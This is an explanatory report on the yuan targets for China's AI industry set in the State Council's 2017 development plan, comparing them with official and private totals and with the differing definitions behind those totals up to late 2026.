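# China's 2017 targets for the size of its AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030

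## What did the 2017 plan set as targets?

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is China's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The State Council, the country's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Most of the plan deals with research, talent, applications, law and ethics, but it also sets two targets, in yuan, for the size of China's AI industry in each of 2020, 2025 and 2030. One covers the core AI industry, meaning the businesses that make AI itself. The other covers related industries that the core industry is expected to stimulate.

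Two of the three target dates have passed, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has announced totals to compare with the targets. Whether China met them depends heavily on what one counts, an ambiguity that begins in the plan itself.

### Six figures in a timetable

The plan began in July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and a group of fellow academicians in science and engineering proposed a national AI research programme. The leadership quickly took up the idea, as the vice-minister of science, Li Meng, told reporters at a briefing (State Council Information Office, 2017). The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the central planning ministry) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the plan with help from several hundred experts.

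Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan into English, thought it typical of its kind. In *China's Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, they likened it to "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives", but added that officials spend real political capital on such documents and put considerable resources behind them. The yuan figures stand out on this list because they look checkable.

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) sets its targets in a timetable of three steps. Chinese AI should keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, some of it should lead the world by 2025, and China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each step has three items, and the second, on the industry's competitiveness, contains the yuan figures. These six figures are the only quantities in the timetable apart from dates, and each is a minimum, because the Chinese verb is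 always "exceed". The dollar values below use the July 2017 exchange rate of about 6.77 yuan to the dollar, as does the Reuters report *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges U.S. dominance* (Cadell and Jourdan, 2017).

| Target year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | over 5 trillion yuan ($738 billion) |
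| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) | over 10 trillion yuan ($1.48 trillion) |

The timetable gives no growth rates, but they can be calculated from the targets in the table. The core industry would have to grow by about 22% a year to get from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 ((400/150)^(1/5) − 1), and by about 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. Related industries would have to grow by about 38% a year up to 2025 and by about 15% a year after that. The target for related industries is 6.7 times the core target in 2020, 12.5 times in 2025 and 10 times in 2030. The State Council did not explain why the ratio nearly doubles and then falls. The changes may only reflect a preference for round numbers.

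The number 150 has caused much confusion because it appears in both the 2020 and 2030 targets for the core industry. The 2020 target is 150 billion *yuan*, or about $22 billion. The 2030 target is 1 trillion yuan, which was worth about 150 billion *dollars* in 2017. Amwal Al Ghad's headline *China wants to be a $150bn artificial intelligence world leader* therefore refers to the 2030 target, which the article converts to $147.7 billion. *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard* (Ma, 2017) gives $147.9 billion for the same target, and the Council on Foreign Relations rounded it to $150 billion. Applying the dollar figure to 2020 makes that year's target nearly seven times too big.

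On the day of the release, The Next Web's *China says it'll be world AI leader by 2025* (2017) mistakenly presented the targets of $22 billion and nearly $60 billion as government spending rather than the size of the industry. The plan's funding section lists public money, guidance funds and venture capital as sources, but gives no total for any of them.

### What the figures measure

All six figures refer to *chanye guimo* (产业规模), usually translated as "industry scale". The term normally means revenue or output, but the State Council did not define it, and English-language accounts worded it slightly differently. The official English announcement, as quoted in McIntyre's *China Wants To Become Leader In Artificial Intelligence, Somehow* (2017), used "total output value". Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) used "output per year" for the 2025 target, and Caixin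 Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* used "annual revenue" for the 2030 target.

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018), then a researcher at Oxford, read the targets as figures for "gross output", a term he preferred to "industry scale" or "market size". He defined an industry's gross output as its sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. GDP instead adds up value added, which is output minus the goods and services used to produce it. Suppose a chip designer sells 40 yuan of chips to a firm that builds them into a face-recognition camera and sells the camera for 100 yuan. If both firms belong to the AI industry, its gross output is 140 yuan, but its value added is at most 100 yuan because the chips count only once. On Ding's reading, dividing 1 trillion yuan by China's GDP would therefore not give AI's share of the economy. His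 reading is an interpretation, since the Chinese text uses only a vaguer term, but the official English wording supports it.

Ding called the line between the core AI industry and related industries "fuzzy" and looked to an earlier government document, the 2016 "Internet Plus" AI implementation plan, for help. That plan separated "core AI technologies" (basic research, chips, sensors, general software, and fields such as computer vision) from eight other types of technology, including smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots. Under that division, the core would consist of firms whose AI serves any industry, and a robot maker would fall outside it.

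The 2017 plan's chapters suggest a broad definition of the core AI industry. The State Council's list of emerging AI industries includes intelligent software and hardware, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, virtual reality, components for networked devices, and smart terminals such as watches, glasses and new-generation smartphones. The plan lists manufacturing, farming, logistics, finance, commerce and home building separately, as industries that will adopt AI. If the core is the first group, it includes robot makers and perhaps a phone maker with far larger sales than any speech-recognition company. But the plan does not tie either group to the yuan figures. It also has no rule for mixed products, so a statistician could count the full price of a car with an AI driving system or only the price of the system.

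The State Council called for annual and mid-term evaluations and put the office for promoting the plan in the science ministry, but it assigned nobody to measure the industry's size in yuan. Five months later MIIT, a different ministry, issued its own action plan for 2018–2020, translated into English by Triolo and Kania (2018) in *Translation*. Some of its benchmarks are exact. Machine translation between Chinese and English should be more than 85% accurate by 2020, and smart TVs should make up over 90% of the television market. Its goals for the industry include no yuan total and no rule for what to count. Attempts to define the core industry statistically came later.

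### The trillion yuan in translation

Most English-language discussion of the targets relies on a single translation by Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania. They published it with their own analysis in August 2017 with New America, a think tank in Washington. According to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, it was among the first major translations from DigiChina, a project on Chinese digital policy that began at New America and is now at Stanford.

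The translation has circulated under two titles. The original PDF, by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), was titled *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. In October 2018, Webster noted that DigiChina had changed "Next" to "New" to match its other work on the subject and had left the rest of the translation unchanged. Some of that work, such as *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018), had already used "New Generation" in February 2018.

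Because the text stayed the same, its wording of the 2020 targets is still confusing. The current version of *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) gives the core industry's 150 billion yuan and then continues, "exceeding 1 trillion RMB as driven by the scale of related industries". (RMB, for renminbi, is the currency whose unit is the yuan.) A reader could easily conclude that the core industry has a second 2020 target of 1 trillion yuan, and that related industries will drive it there. In the Chinese, the core industry is the subject and the verb is *daidong* (带动), to pull along or stimulate, so the core industry exceeds 150 billion yuan and pulls related industries past 1 trillion.

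For 2025 and 2030, the four translators matched the figures in trillions to the right industries but left out the verb *daidong* ("drive"), which the Chinese uses for all three targets. In their versions, the related industries grow alongside the core industry. Other English versions kept the verb. In the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the core industry is to "drive the scale of related industries", and Yicai Global used nearly the same words for the 2030 target. The South China Morning Post's *Here's what China is doing to boost its artificial intelligence capabilities* reversed the relation, describing a core industry "supported by related industries".

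Even a correct translation leaves unclear whether the trillion yuan is the whole turnover of the related industries or only the part that AI brought about. Caixin Global used both readings in one article. It said AI would trigger an *expansion* of more than 1 trillion yuan in related industries by 2020, and would bring their contribution *to* 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. If whole turnover counts, a few large industries with some plausible link to AI could be enough to meet the target. Counting only the added part requires an estimate of how much those industries would have sold without AI, and the plan offers no method for that.

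### How big was the industry in 2017?

The ambition of the first core target depends on the industry's size when the State Council set it, but the plan gives no figure for 2017, as Caixin Global pointed out. Caixin instead used an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan from the market research firm iiMedia. Growing from that to 150 billion by 2020 meant a tenfold increase in three years, or about 115% a year. Ding also used iiMedia's numbers (10 billion yuan for 2016 and about 15 billion for 2017) and arrived at a tenfold rise.

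Ten months after the plan came out, Xinhua (2018), the state news agency, reported a very different estimate. A document released at a robotics conference in Suzhou put the AI industry's 2017 output at more than 70 billion yuan and projected more than 160 billion by 2020. From a base of 70 billion, output would only have to slightly more than double to meet the State Council's target, growing about 29% a year.

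Ding said that the State Council might have had an estimate other than iiMedia's in mind, and there are reasons to think so. If the industry started from 15.2 billion yuan, it would have to more than double every year until 2020 and then slow to 22% annual growth. Starting from 70 billion, it would grow 29% a year to 2020, 22% to 2025 and 20% to 2030, which looks much more like a planner's path. The lower estimate also appeared alongside a forecast far below the target. A repost of iResearch's *2017 中国人工智能产业报告* (2017) gives the same 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, though Caixin credited the figure to a different research firm, and forecasts just 34.4 billion for 2019. Another year at that pace would have brought the industry to about 52 billion yuan in 2020, roughly a third of the target. The "Internet Plus" plan for 2016–2018, as Ding described it, also already aimed for an AI market in the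 hundreds of billions of yuan, which makes little sense if officials thought the industry stood at 10 or 15 billion.

None of this proves that the planners started from 70 billion. The conference document was written when the 2020 target was already known, and its forecast was just above that target. But the tenfold rise reported in the early coverage was probably too large, because it compared a narrow private estimate with a target based on a broader official idea of the industry.

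Foreign forecasters didn't agree on what an AI industry was either. Ding compared the 2025 target with predictions of the *world* market for that year, which the McKinsey Global Institute found ranged from $644 million to $126 billion, a nearly 200-fold difference. The two Chinese estimates for 2017 differ by a factor of 4.6, while the plan requires the core industry to grow by a factor of 2.7 between 2020 and 2025. Changing the definition could therefore raise the total more than five years of planned growth would.

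## Were the core industry targets met by the official figures?

According to the latest official figures, China has met all three targets for its core AI industry, including the 2030 target five years early. MIIT puts the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and 20% above the State Council's 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan.

The 2020 target of 150 billion yuan is much harder to judge, because two official bodies were counting very differently at the time. For 2019, MIIT put the core industry at 51 billion yuan, while figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry, imply about 263 billion.

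### 2020: a fivefold disagreement

In May 2018 MIIT's chief engineer, Zhang Feng, said the core industry was likely to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, according to Xinhua's *China’s AI-related industries to exceed over 1 trln by 2020* (2018). Zhang was repeating the State Council's target as a forecast, so his statement is weak evidence of where the industry was heading. Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019) reports lower figures from the Internet Society of China, an industry association. The society put the market at 33.9 billion yuan in 2018 and forecast 50 billion for 2019 and 71 billion for 2020, which is less than half the target.

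MIIT's total for 2019 almost exactly matched the society's prediction. On 15 September 2020, vice-minister Wang Zhijun told an expo in Chongqing that the core industry had reached 51 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). To meet the target, the industry had to nearly triple in 2020, most of which had passed when Wang spoke. If it grew by 42%, as the society's forecasts imply, it would have reached about 72 billion yuan.

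Four months later, in January, Xinhua (2021) reported that CAICT put China's "AI industry" at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% from 2019. That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, roughly five times Wang's figure. On CAICT's count, the industry had passed the 2020 target by 2019 at the latest.

Wang spoke of the "core" industry and CAICT did not, so CAICT may have included businesses that Wang left out. Estimates of the world market also suggest a difference in definition. The Internet Society, whose numbers are close to Wang's, gave China 12.56% of the global AI market in 2018, which implies a world total of about 270 billion yuan, or $39 billion. According to Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds 40 bln USD in 2020* (2021), CAICT put the world industry at $156.5 billion in 2020, up 12%, which implies about $140 billion for 2019. The world's AI sales surely did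 not more than triple between 2018 and 2019, so CAICT seems to have counted more kinds of business everywhere rather than exaggerated Chinese sales alone.

The market research firm iResearch's estimates for 2020 fell between the two official counts and very near the target. In a July 2021 report, iResearch (2021) put the core industry at over 150 billion yuan in 2020. Six months later, iResearch's *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) gave figures of 115.7 billion for 2019 and 158.5 billion for 2020, the latter about 6% above the target. The firm based these estimates on expert interviews and desk research. Its definition of the core industry covers computer vision, speech, conversational AI, machine learning (including self-driving), knowledge graphs, language processing and AI chips. It separately counts the other hardware, software and services that customers buy to make the AI work.

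iResearch's numbers also changed a great deal over time. Its figure for 2019 is more than three times what the firm had forecast in 2017. The industry may have beaten the forecast, but a broader count probably explains much of the difference.

So the answer for 2020 changes with the count:

| Count | Core industry in 2020 | Was the 150 billion target met? |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT's 2019 total, with growth at the Internet Society's forecast rate | about 72 billion yuan | No, by more than half |
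| iResearch's estimate | 158.5 billion yuan | Yes, narrowly |
| CAICT's estimate | 303.1 billion yuan | Yes, twice over |

An official statement that China had met the target is hard to find. Xinhua did not mention the target in either of its reports on CAICT's total, although it could easily have presented the 303.1 billion figure as a success.

Of the three counts, iResearch's best fits the one the planners probably had in mind. Growth from the Suzhou document's 70 billion yuan in 2017 to iResearch's 115.7 billion in 2019 works out to about 29% a year, the pace the target required. CAICT's 263 billion would mean the industry almost quadrupled in those two years, and Wang's 51 billion would mean it shrank. The argument is rough, because the fit could be a coincidence and iResearch knew the target when it made its estimate, but it makes it more likely that the target was narrowly met than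 that it was missed or exceeded by a wide margin.

### 2025: the 400 billion mark

The earliest report that the industry had passed the 2025 target seems to date from 24 June 2022, three and a half years before the deadline. MIIT minister Xiao Yaqing told a conference in Tianjin that the core industry "has exceeded 400 billion yuan", according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). The state-run newspaper did not say which year the total covered, but it was probably 2021. CAICT later put the core industry at 508 billion yuan in 2022, up 18%, which implies about 430 billion for 2021.

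Xiao's total is nearly eight times the one Wang gave for the end of 2019. Much of that increase must come from a change in what the ministry counted. Wang reported more than 2,600 AI firms and Xiao reported more than 3,000, so if both used the same definition, the average firm's sales would have risen from about 20 million yuan to more than 130 million in two and a half years. CAICT's figures show much slower industry growth, of 15% in 2020 and about 42% in 2021.

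The ministry nevertheless seems to have treated the two totals as one series. Global Times' *Nation’s AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year* (2023) reports MIIT's claim that the sector grew by 700% between 2019 and 2022. That is an eightfold increase, and eight times 51 billion is 408 billion, very close to Xiao's figure. CAICT's own totals for 2019 and 2022 differ by only 93%. The 700% therefore seems to come from dividing a broad total by a narrow one.

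Even if the two MIIT totals came from a single count and the 400 billion yuan figure was for 2021, steady growth between them would put the industry at about 143 billion yuan in 2020, just short of that year's target.

The official figures for 2022 agree much better. On 25 February 2023, an MIIT official, Ren Aiguang, put the core industry at over 500 billion yuan, in line with CAICT's 508 billion. News outlets differed over what CAICT had measured. China Banking News called the 508 billion "added value", while Huanqiu's *我国已发布超10亿参数规模大模型79个* (2023) used *chanye guimo* ("industry scale"), the term used in the plan.

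MIIT then kept its round figure of 500 billion for almost a year. Vice-minister Xu Xiaolan repeated it in July 2023, according to Ma's *China to accelerate AI industry policies* (2023), and Huanqiu's *我国人工智能企业数量超4400家 算力总规模全球第二* (2024) gave the same ministry figure the following January. By then the number of AI firms in these announcements had risen from nearly 4,000 to more than 4,400. The ministry's totals in these years are best read as thresholds the industry had passed, and they are too coarse for calculating annual growth.

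The usual total for 2023 is 578.4 billion yuan. Global Times' *China boasts 4,400 AI firms as sector leads industrial transformation* (2024) cites a report by the Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies for this total and gives growth of 13.9%. CGTN's *Data becomes the commanding height of AI competition in China* (2024) gives the same total, from a report at an internet industry conference, but with growth of 18%. The lower rate is consistent with CAICT's 2022 total of 508 billion yuan. CAICT had reported 18% growth for 2022, and that rate may have been carried over by mistake.

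Wang, Xiao and Ren all announced their totals for these years in conference speeches, and the state media reports don't explain how the ministry counted, which weakens the totals as evidence. But they are far enough above the 2025 target of 400 billion yuan that judging whether it was met doesn't require much precision. The reported total was already 45% above the target by 2023, and the ministry's figure for 2025 was three times the target.

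### 2030: past 1 trillion in 2025

MIIT announced the 2025 total in stages. At a national industry conference on 26 December 2025, it put the figure at more than 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). That was enough to pass the 2030 target, but the year had not ended, so the total must have been partly a projection.

Less than four weeks later, the ministry raised the figure to 1.2 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reported from a press conference on 21 January that the core industry "was expected to exceed" that amount in 2025, and Caixin's *China’s AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) also treated the number as an estimate. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reported that on 5 March the minister,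 Li Lecheng, put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan without calling the figure an estimate.

CAICT was more careful than the minister, even though it spoke five months later, in August 2026. It estimated that the industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). This adds little independent support for the minister's number, because CAICT belongs to the ministry and may well have supplied that number.

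The most recent announcement came on 2 December 2026. Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department, said the core industry "has surpassed 1.2 trillion yuan", according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Xinhua gave no year for the total. It is probably the 2025 figure again, because a 2026 total of that size would mean that growth had suddenly fallen from 40% a year to almost zero.

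This table lists the totals in the order they were announced. Where the reports name the year a total covers, it was announced after that year had ended, except for the total from December 2025.

| Announced | Body | Year covered | Billion yuan | Words used | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2020 | MIIT | 2019 | 51 | core industry "had hit" | Xinhua |
| Jan 2021 | CAICT | 2020 | 303.1 | "AI industry", with no "core" | Xinhua |
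| Jan 2022 | iResearch | 2020 | 158.5 | market size of core products (in Chinese) | iResearch |
| June 2022 | MIIT | not stated | over 400 | core industry "has exceeded" | Global Times |
| Feb 2023 | MIIT | not stated | over 500 | core industry "exceeding" | Global Times |
| 2023 | CAICT | 2022 | 508 | core industry scale (in Chinese) | Huanqiu |
| June 2024 | Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies | 2023 | 578.4 | core industry "reached" | Global Times |
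| Dec 2025 | MIIT | 2025 | over 1,000 | core industry "exceeding" | Xinhua |
| Jan 2026 | MIIT | 2025 | over 1,200 | core industry "expected to exceed" | Xinhua |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 2025 | over 1,200 | core industry "valued at more than" | Xinhua |
| Aug 2026 | CAICT | 2025 | over 1,200 | AI industry "estimated to exceed" | Xinhua |
| Dec 2026 | MIIT | not stated | over 1,200 | core industry "has surpassed" | Xinhua |

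The table has no row for 2024. Official sources imply a figure for that year between about 700 billion and about 860 billion yuan, and anywhere in that range, the industry passed 1 trillion yuan during 2025. It roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, growing by about 44% a year, compared with 13.9% in 2023.

The finding that China met its 2030 target early is less certain than the finding that it met its 2025 target. If the true total for 2025 were only half of what MIIT reported, the industry would still have beaten the 2025 target by 50%. But if the total were just over a sixth lower than reported, it would fall below the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan. That target would then be unmet but within easy reach, since China would have until 2030 to make up the difference.

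### What forecasters expected

Chinese forecasters expected far less than 1.2 trillion yuan by 2025. In January 2021 Xinhua cited an iResearch projection of more than 450 billion for 2025, which iResearch raised to 486.9 billion a year later. In February 2023 Global Times reported a forecast of more than 600 billion in 2026, after growth of 24.8% a year, and attributed it to the China Center for Information Industry Development. iResearch had published the same total, year and growth rate thirteen months earlier, so the two are probably the same forecast.

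A longer-range forecast also looks far too low. In January 2024, the research firm CCID Consulting predicted that the industry would reach 1.73 trillion yuan by 2035, according to *China AI industry to see scale reach over $240b* (Fan, 2024). If the industry kept growing at the 40% rate CAICT reported for 2025, it would pass that level in 2027.

The forecasters may have underestimated the boom in large language models, but some were also measuring a smaller industry. iResearch put the core industry at 199.8 billion yuan for 2021, less than half the 430 billion that CAICT's figures imply. Its forecasts therefore can't fairly be compared with MIIT's later totals.

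Using a narrower count, iResearch forecast a core industry of 486.9 billion yuan in 2025, which would still exceed that year's target by about 22%. The industry would not yet have met the 2030 target and would need to grow by about 15% a year to reach it. iResearch made this forecast before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so an up-to-date estimate on the same definition could well be higher.

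## What do the official totals count, and why do they disagree?

Applications make up more than half of the core AI industry in the official totals. This category includes AI smartphones, computers and internet-connected cars. Computing power and other infrastructure make up most of the rest, and AI models account for comparatively little. The totals disagree because there is no common rule for which businesses belong to the industry, or for how much of a product's price to count when AI is only one part of it.

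This uncertainty hardly affects whether the 2025 target was met. By CAICT's figures, the industry exceeded 400 billion yuan that year even without revenue from applications. The uncertainty matters more for the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan, because infrastructure and models alone had reached little more than half that amount by 2025.

### CAICT's three layers

CAICT divides the industry into infrastructure, models and frameworks, and applications. MIIT's 2024 guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南*, uses similar layers. In the guide, infrastructure means computing power, algorithms and data. Frameworks are the software tools for developing models, and applications are uses of AI in particular industries.

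TechNode reported CAICT's 2024 revenue figures for the three layers, which add up to 907.9 billion yuan. For 2025, China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) gives CAICT's shares and growth rates but no amounts. The amounts can be estimated by applying either the growth rates to the 2024 figures or the shares to 1.2 trillion yuan.

| Layer | 2024 (billion yuan) | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | 2025 from growth rates | 2025 from shares |
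|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 309.9 | 54% | 59% | about 493 | about 456 |
| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 18% | 189% | about 91 | about 84 |
| Applications | 566.5 | 13% | 22% | about 691 | about 660 |
| Total | 907.9 | 24% | 40% | about 1,275 | 1,200 |

The higher estimates are probably closer to what CAICT calculated, because it put the total at *over* 1.2 trillion yuan and 40% growth from 907.9 billion gives about 1.27 trillion.

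CAICT attributed the growth of applications in 2024 to AI smartphones, computers and connected vehicles. These products arguably belong in the core industry, because the State Council's 2017 list of emerging AI industries includes smart terminals and self-driving vehicles. But MIIT's definition of applications also extends to industries that only adopt AI, which the plan lists separately. For example, if a software firm sells a steel mill a system for spotting defects, the sale belongs in the core industry but the mill's steel does not.

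CAICT does not appear to have published a method that shows where it draws this line. The first page of its *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026) gives the 2024 total as CAICT's own estimate, then gives the number of AI firms without first explaining the estimate.

A common rule for what counts as the AI industry may be coming. In March 2025 MIIT circulated a draft list of planned standards, *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), which includes a reference for drawing the boundary of the AI industry and a method for identifying AI companies. Both are voluntary, and the ministry allowed 12 months for each. CAICT is the lead drafter, and by August 2026 China Daily had reported that the institute led the drafting of two such standards, meant to unify industry statistics. CAICT had by then been publishing totals for more than five years.

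### When a phone counts as AI

Suppose a phone sells for 3,000 yuan and contains an AI chip that the phone maker bought for 300. The phone adds 300 yuan to the AI industry's total if statisticians count only the chip, and 3,000 if they count the whole phone. If they measure gross output, they count the chip maker's sale as well as the phone's, which adds 3,300. If the phone maker produced the chip itself, there would be no separate chip sale, and gross output would be 3,000.

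Counting whole devices can also inflate the AI industry's growth. When a manufacturer adds an AI assistant to a phone it already sells, the phone's full price can count toward the industry's total, even if the company sells no more phones than before.

In the magazine Xinmin Weekly, Chen (2025), in *人工智能产业，大爆发*, put China's market for consumer AI hardware at 1.17 trillion yuan in 2024. That is about twice CAICT's figure for the whole applications layer and well above its total for the entire AI industry, so CAICT must have left out many of these devices or counted only part of their price. Its total may still include a lot of ordinary phone and car hardware, but nobody outside the institute can tell how much because it hasn't published its method.

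Relabelled devices also cannot explain most of the recent growth. The growth rates imply that the industry grew by roughly 367 billion yuan in 2025, with infrastructure accounting for about 183 billion of the increase and models and frameworks for about 60 billion. Revenue from models nearly tripled, which fits with a boom in their use. CAICT expected customers of Chinese public cloud services to process about 2,000 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write) in 2025, compared with 114 trillion in 2024 by the market research firm IDC's count.

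### Which targets survive without applications?

Without applications, infrastructure and models total about 341 billion yuan in 2024, 15% below the 2025 target. In 2025 they total between 540 billion and 584 billion, depending on which column of the table one uses, and exceed the target by 35% to 46%. Infrastructure alone would be enough to meet it. On this narrow count, China met the 2025 target on time rather than years early.

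By the same count, the industry had still not met the 2030 target in 2025. Infrastructure and models would have to grow by 11% to 13% a year to reach 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which looks easy after a year in which they grew by more than half.

The test is much rougher for 2020, because the growth rates only allow the size of each layer to be calculated back to 2023. Infrastructure and models made up about 31% of the industry that year. The same share of CAICT's 303.1 billion yuan total for 2020 would be about 95 billion, well short of the 150 billion target. The mix could easily have been different three years earlier, so this is only weak evidence that CAICT's 2020 total met the target because it included applications.

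Leaving out all applications revenue is stricter than the plan itself. For the industry to have reached 1 trillion yuan in 2025, at least 60% to 70% of that revenue has to count. One can therefore say that China met the 2030 target five years early if whole devices count, but probably not if only the AI chip and software inside each phone count.

The test is too lenient in another respect, because infrastructure revenue can also include double counting, for example when a chip maker sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, which rents out the computing power. But the 2025 target would still be met by this measure unless repeated sales made up more than a quarter of the revenue from infrastructure and models. And if the plan's targets are for gross output, as Ding argued, sales between AI firms belong in the total.

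### Two totals for 2024

The official series has a break in 2024. In March 2025, Chen put the core industry at "nearly 600 billion yuan" as of the end of 2024. Later that year, CAICT put its 2024 total at over 900 billion yuan, about 50% higher.

Part of the gap probably comes from reusing an old figure with a later date. The usual total for 2023 was 578.4 billion yuan, which rounds to "nearly 600 billion". If the industry had been that size at the end of 2024, it would have grown by less than 4% in a year when CAICT found 24% growth.

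An old number can't explain the whole break, though. Growth of 24% to 900 billion yuan implies a 2023 total of about 726 billion, which is 26% more than the 578.4 billion published at the time. That figure came from a different institute, but its growth rate fits CAICT's total for 2022, so it seems to continue CAICT's series. CAICT has therefore either widened its definition since then or found revenue that the earlier count missed.

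Another institute under MIIT, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), gives the 900 billion yuan figure a different date. Its *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026) cites ministry data for a core industry of more than 900 billion yuan as of September 2025, and gives the number of AI firms at that date as more than 5,300. TechNode reported the same number of firms for September 2025 but dated the 900 billion yuan to 2024, as CAICT itself does. CCID probably applied the date of the firm count to both figures. Arithmetic can't prove this, because 900 billion yuan in nine months is exactly the pace needed to reach 1.2 trillion in a year.

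The break matters little for the 2025 target, which even the older total for 2023 comfortably exceeds, but it matters a great deal for the 2030 target. Applying CAICT's growth of 24% and then 40% to the older 578.4 billion yuan gives about 1,004 billion in 2025, less than half a percent above the 2030 target. Applying only the 40% growth to the "nearly 600 billion" for 2024 gives about 840 billion, which falls short of it. Both calculations mix one count's level with another's growth rate, but they show how much of the early success on the 2030 target could come from the revision.

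### CCID's 4.77 trillion yuan

CCID also has its own total, nearly four times CAICT's. In *智能经济的“五维”架构体系与核心产业规模*, its researchers Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put the revenue of the "core industries of the intelligent economy" at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, up from 2 trillion in 2023. Products account for 3.19 trillion of the 2025 figure and services for 1.58 trillion.

They explain more of their method than CAICT does. They selected 91 categories from the national classification of industries, graded each one's degree of intelligence on a five-step scale, and multiplied its revenue by a coefficient for its grade, so that only part of a less intelligent category's revenue counts. This is a sensible way to handle products that are only partly AI, but the result depends on the coefficients, which their article does not list.

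In an English report for China Daily, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, Ma (2026) described this total as revenue in the "AI core sector". Readers can therefore find two figures for China's core AI industry in 2025, 1.2 trillion and 4.77 trillion yuan, from two institutes under the same ministry.

CCID's total is of little use for judging the 2017 targets. By that count, the industry in 2023 was already twice the size targeted for 2030, so the planners are unlikely to have meant anything so broad. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the economic value still comes from traditional rule-based algorithms, with large models only beginning to contribute. Much of the total may therefore be ordinary automation. The plan predates today's large language models and never required any particular technique, but that is a better reason to count older forms of AI than to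 count every machine that follows fixed rules.

Estimates of the market for AI models differ even more. CCID put the market for large-model "solutions" at 3.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, while CAICT's shares imply about 84 billion yuan for models and frameworks over the full year. The two categories sound alike, but CCID's is clearly narrower.

### What statisticians would count

In *人工智能统计与核算问题研究*, the Chinese statisticians Peng, Peng and Chen (2022) found no unified standard for the statistical accounting of AI in China or abroad, and concluded that official statistics had fallen behind the industry. They proposed dividing AI into foundations, goods, services and applications, and matched each group to codes in the national classification of industries.

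Their list shows how hard it is to draw the boundary. It runs from chip making to beekeeping, because a farm with smart equipment is also an application of AI. Most of the codes carry an asterisk, which in Chinese classifications marks an industry that belongs only in part, so someone still has to decide how large that part is. The three also warned that the layers can overlap, especially products and applications.

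They also outlined a satellite account for AI, a set of tables that regroups national accounts data around a single theme. It would measure output as well as value added, which, unlike revenue, counts the chip inside a phone only once.

Four years later, Zhu, Geng and He (2026), in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, still saw an "urgent need" for a monitoring system. Geng works at the research institute of the National Bureau of Statistics, so the bureau had probably not issued a classification for AI when they presented the paper at a statistics conference in May 2026. The bureau does have a classification for the digital economy, whose core industries produced 14.09 trillion yuan of value added in 2024, or 10.5% of GDP, according to its *Value Added of China’s Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). A similar figure for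 AI could be compared with GDP, but it would be smaller than a revenue total, which would make the targets harder to meet than the plan probably intended.

Zhu and colleagues divide the core AI industry into computing power, data services, algorithm models and intelligent terminals, and postpone covering industries that only apply AI. They include every firm in certain industries. To find AI firms elsewhere, they search company descriptions for 110 keywords, including "deep learning" and "machine vision" but also "database" and "blockchain". Government departments then confirm the matches.

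Statisticians can repeat this procedure, but it defines the AI industry broadly. It counts some industries in full, including computer manufacturing, online platforms for everyday services, and digital content for games, so the full price of an ordinary laptop would be part of the total.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on an unnamed "Region A", which is probably Zhejiang because the heading of their industry list names that province. They give no total in yuan. In 2024 the number of firms rose by 14.7% and revenue by 11.6%, so average revenue per firm fell by almost 3%. Total profit fell by 2.1%, and computing services made a loss.

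Revenue therefore grew less than half as fast as CAICT's national total did that year. A single region proves little about the country, and including whole industries full of ordinary computers and websites would pull down the average even if AI grew quickly. Still, the result shows that a broader definition can make the industry larger but its growth slower. It also shows that revenue can rise towards a target while profits shrink.

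### Do the local totals add up?

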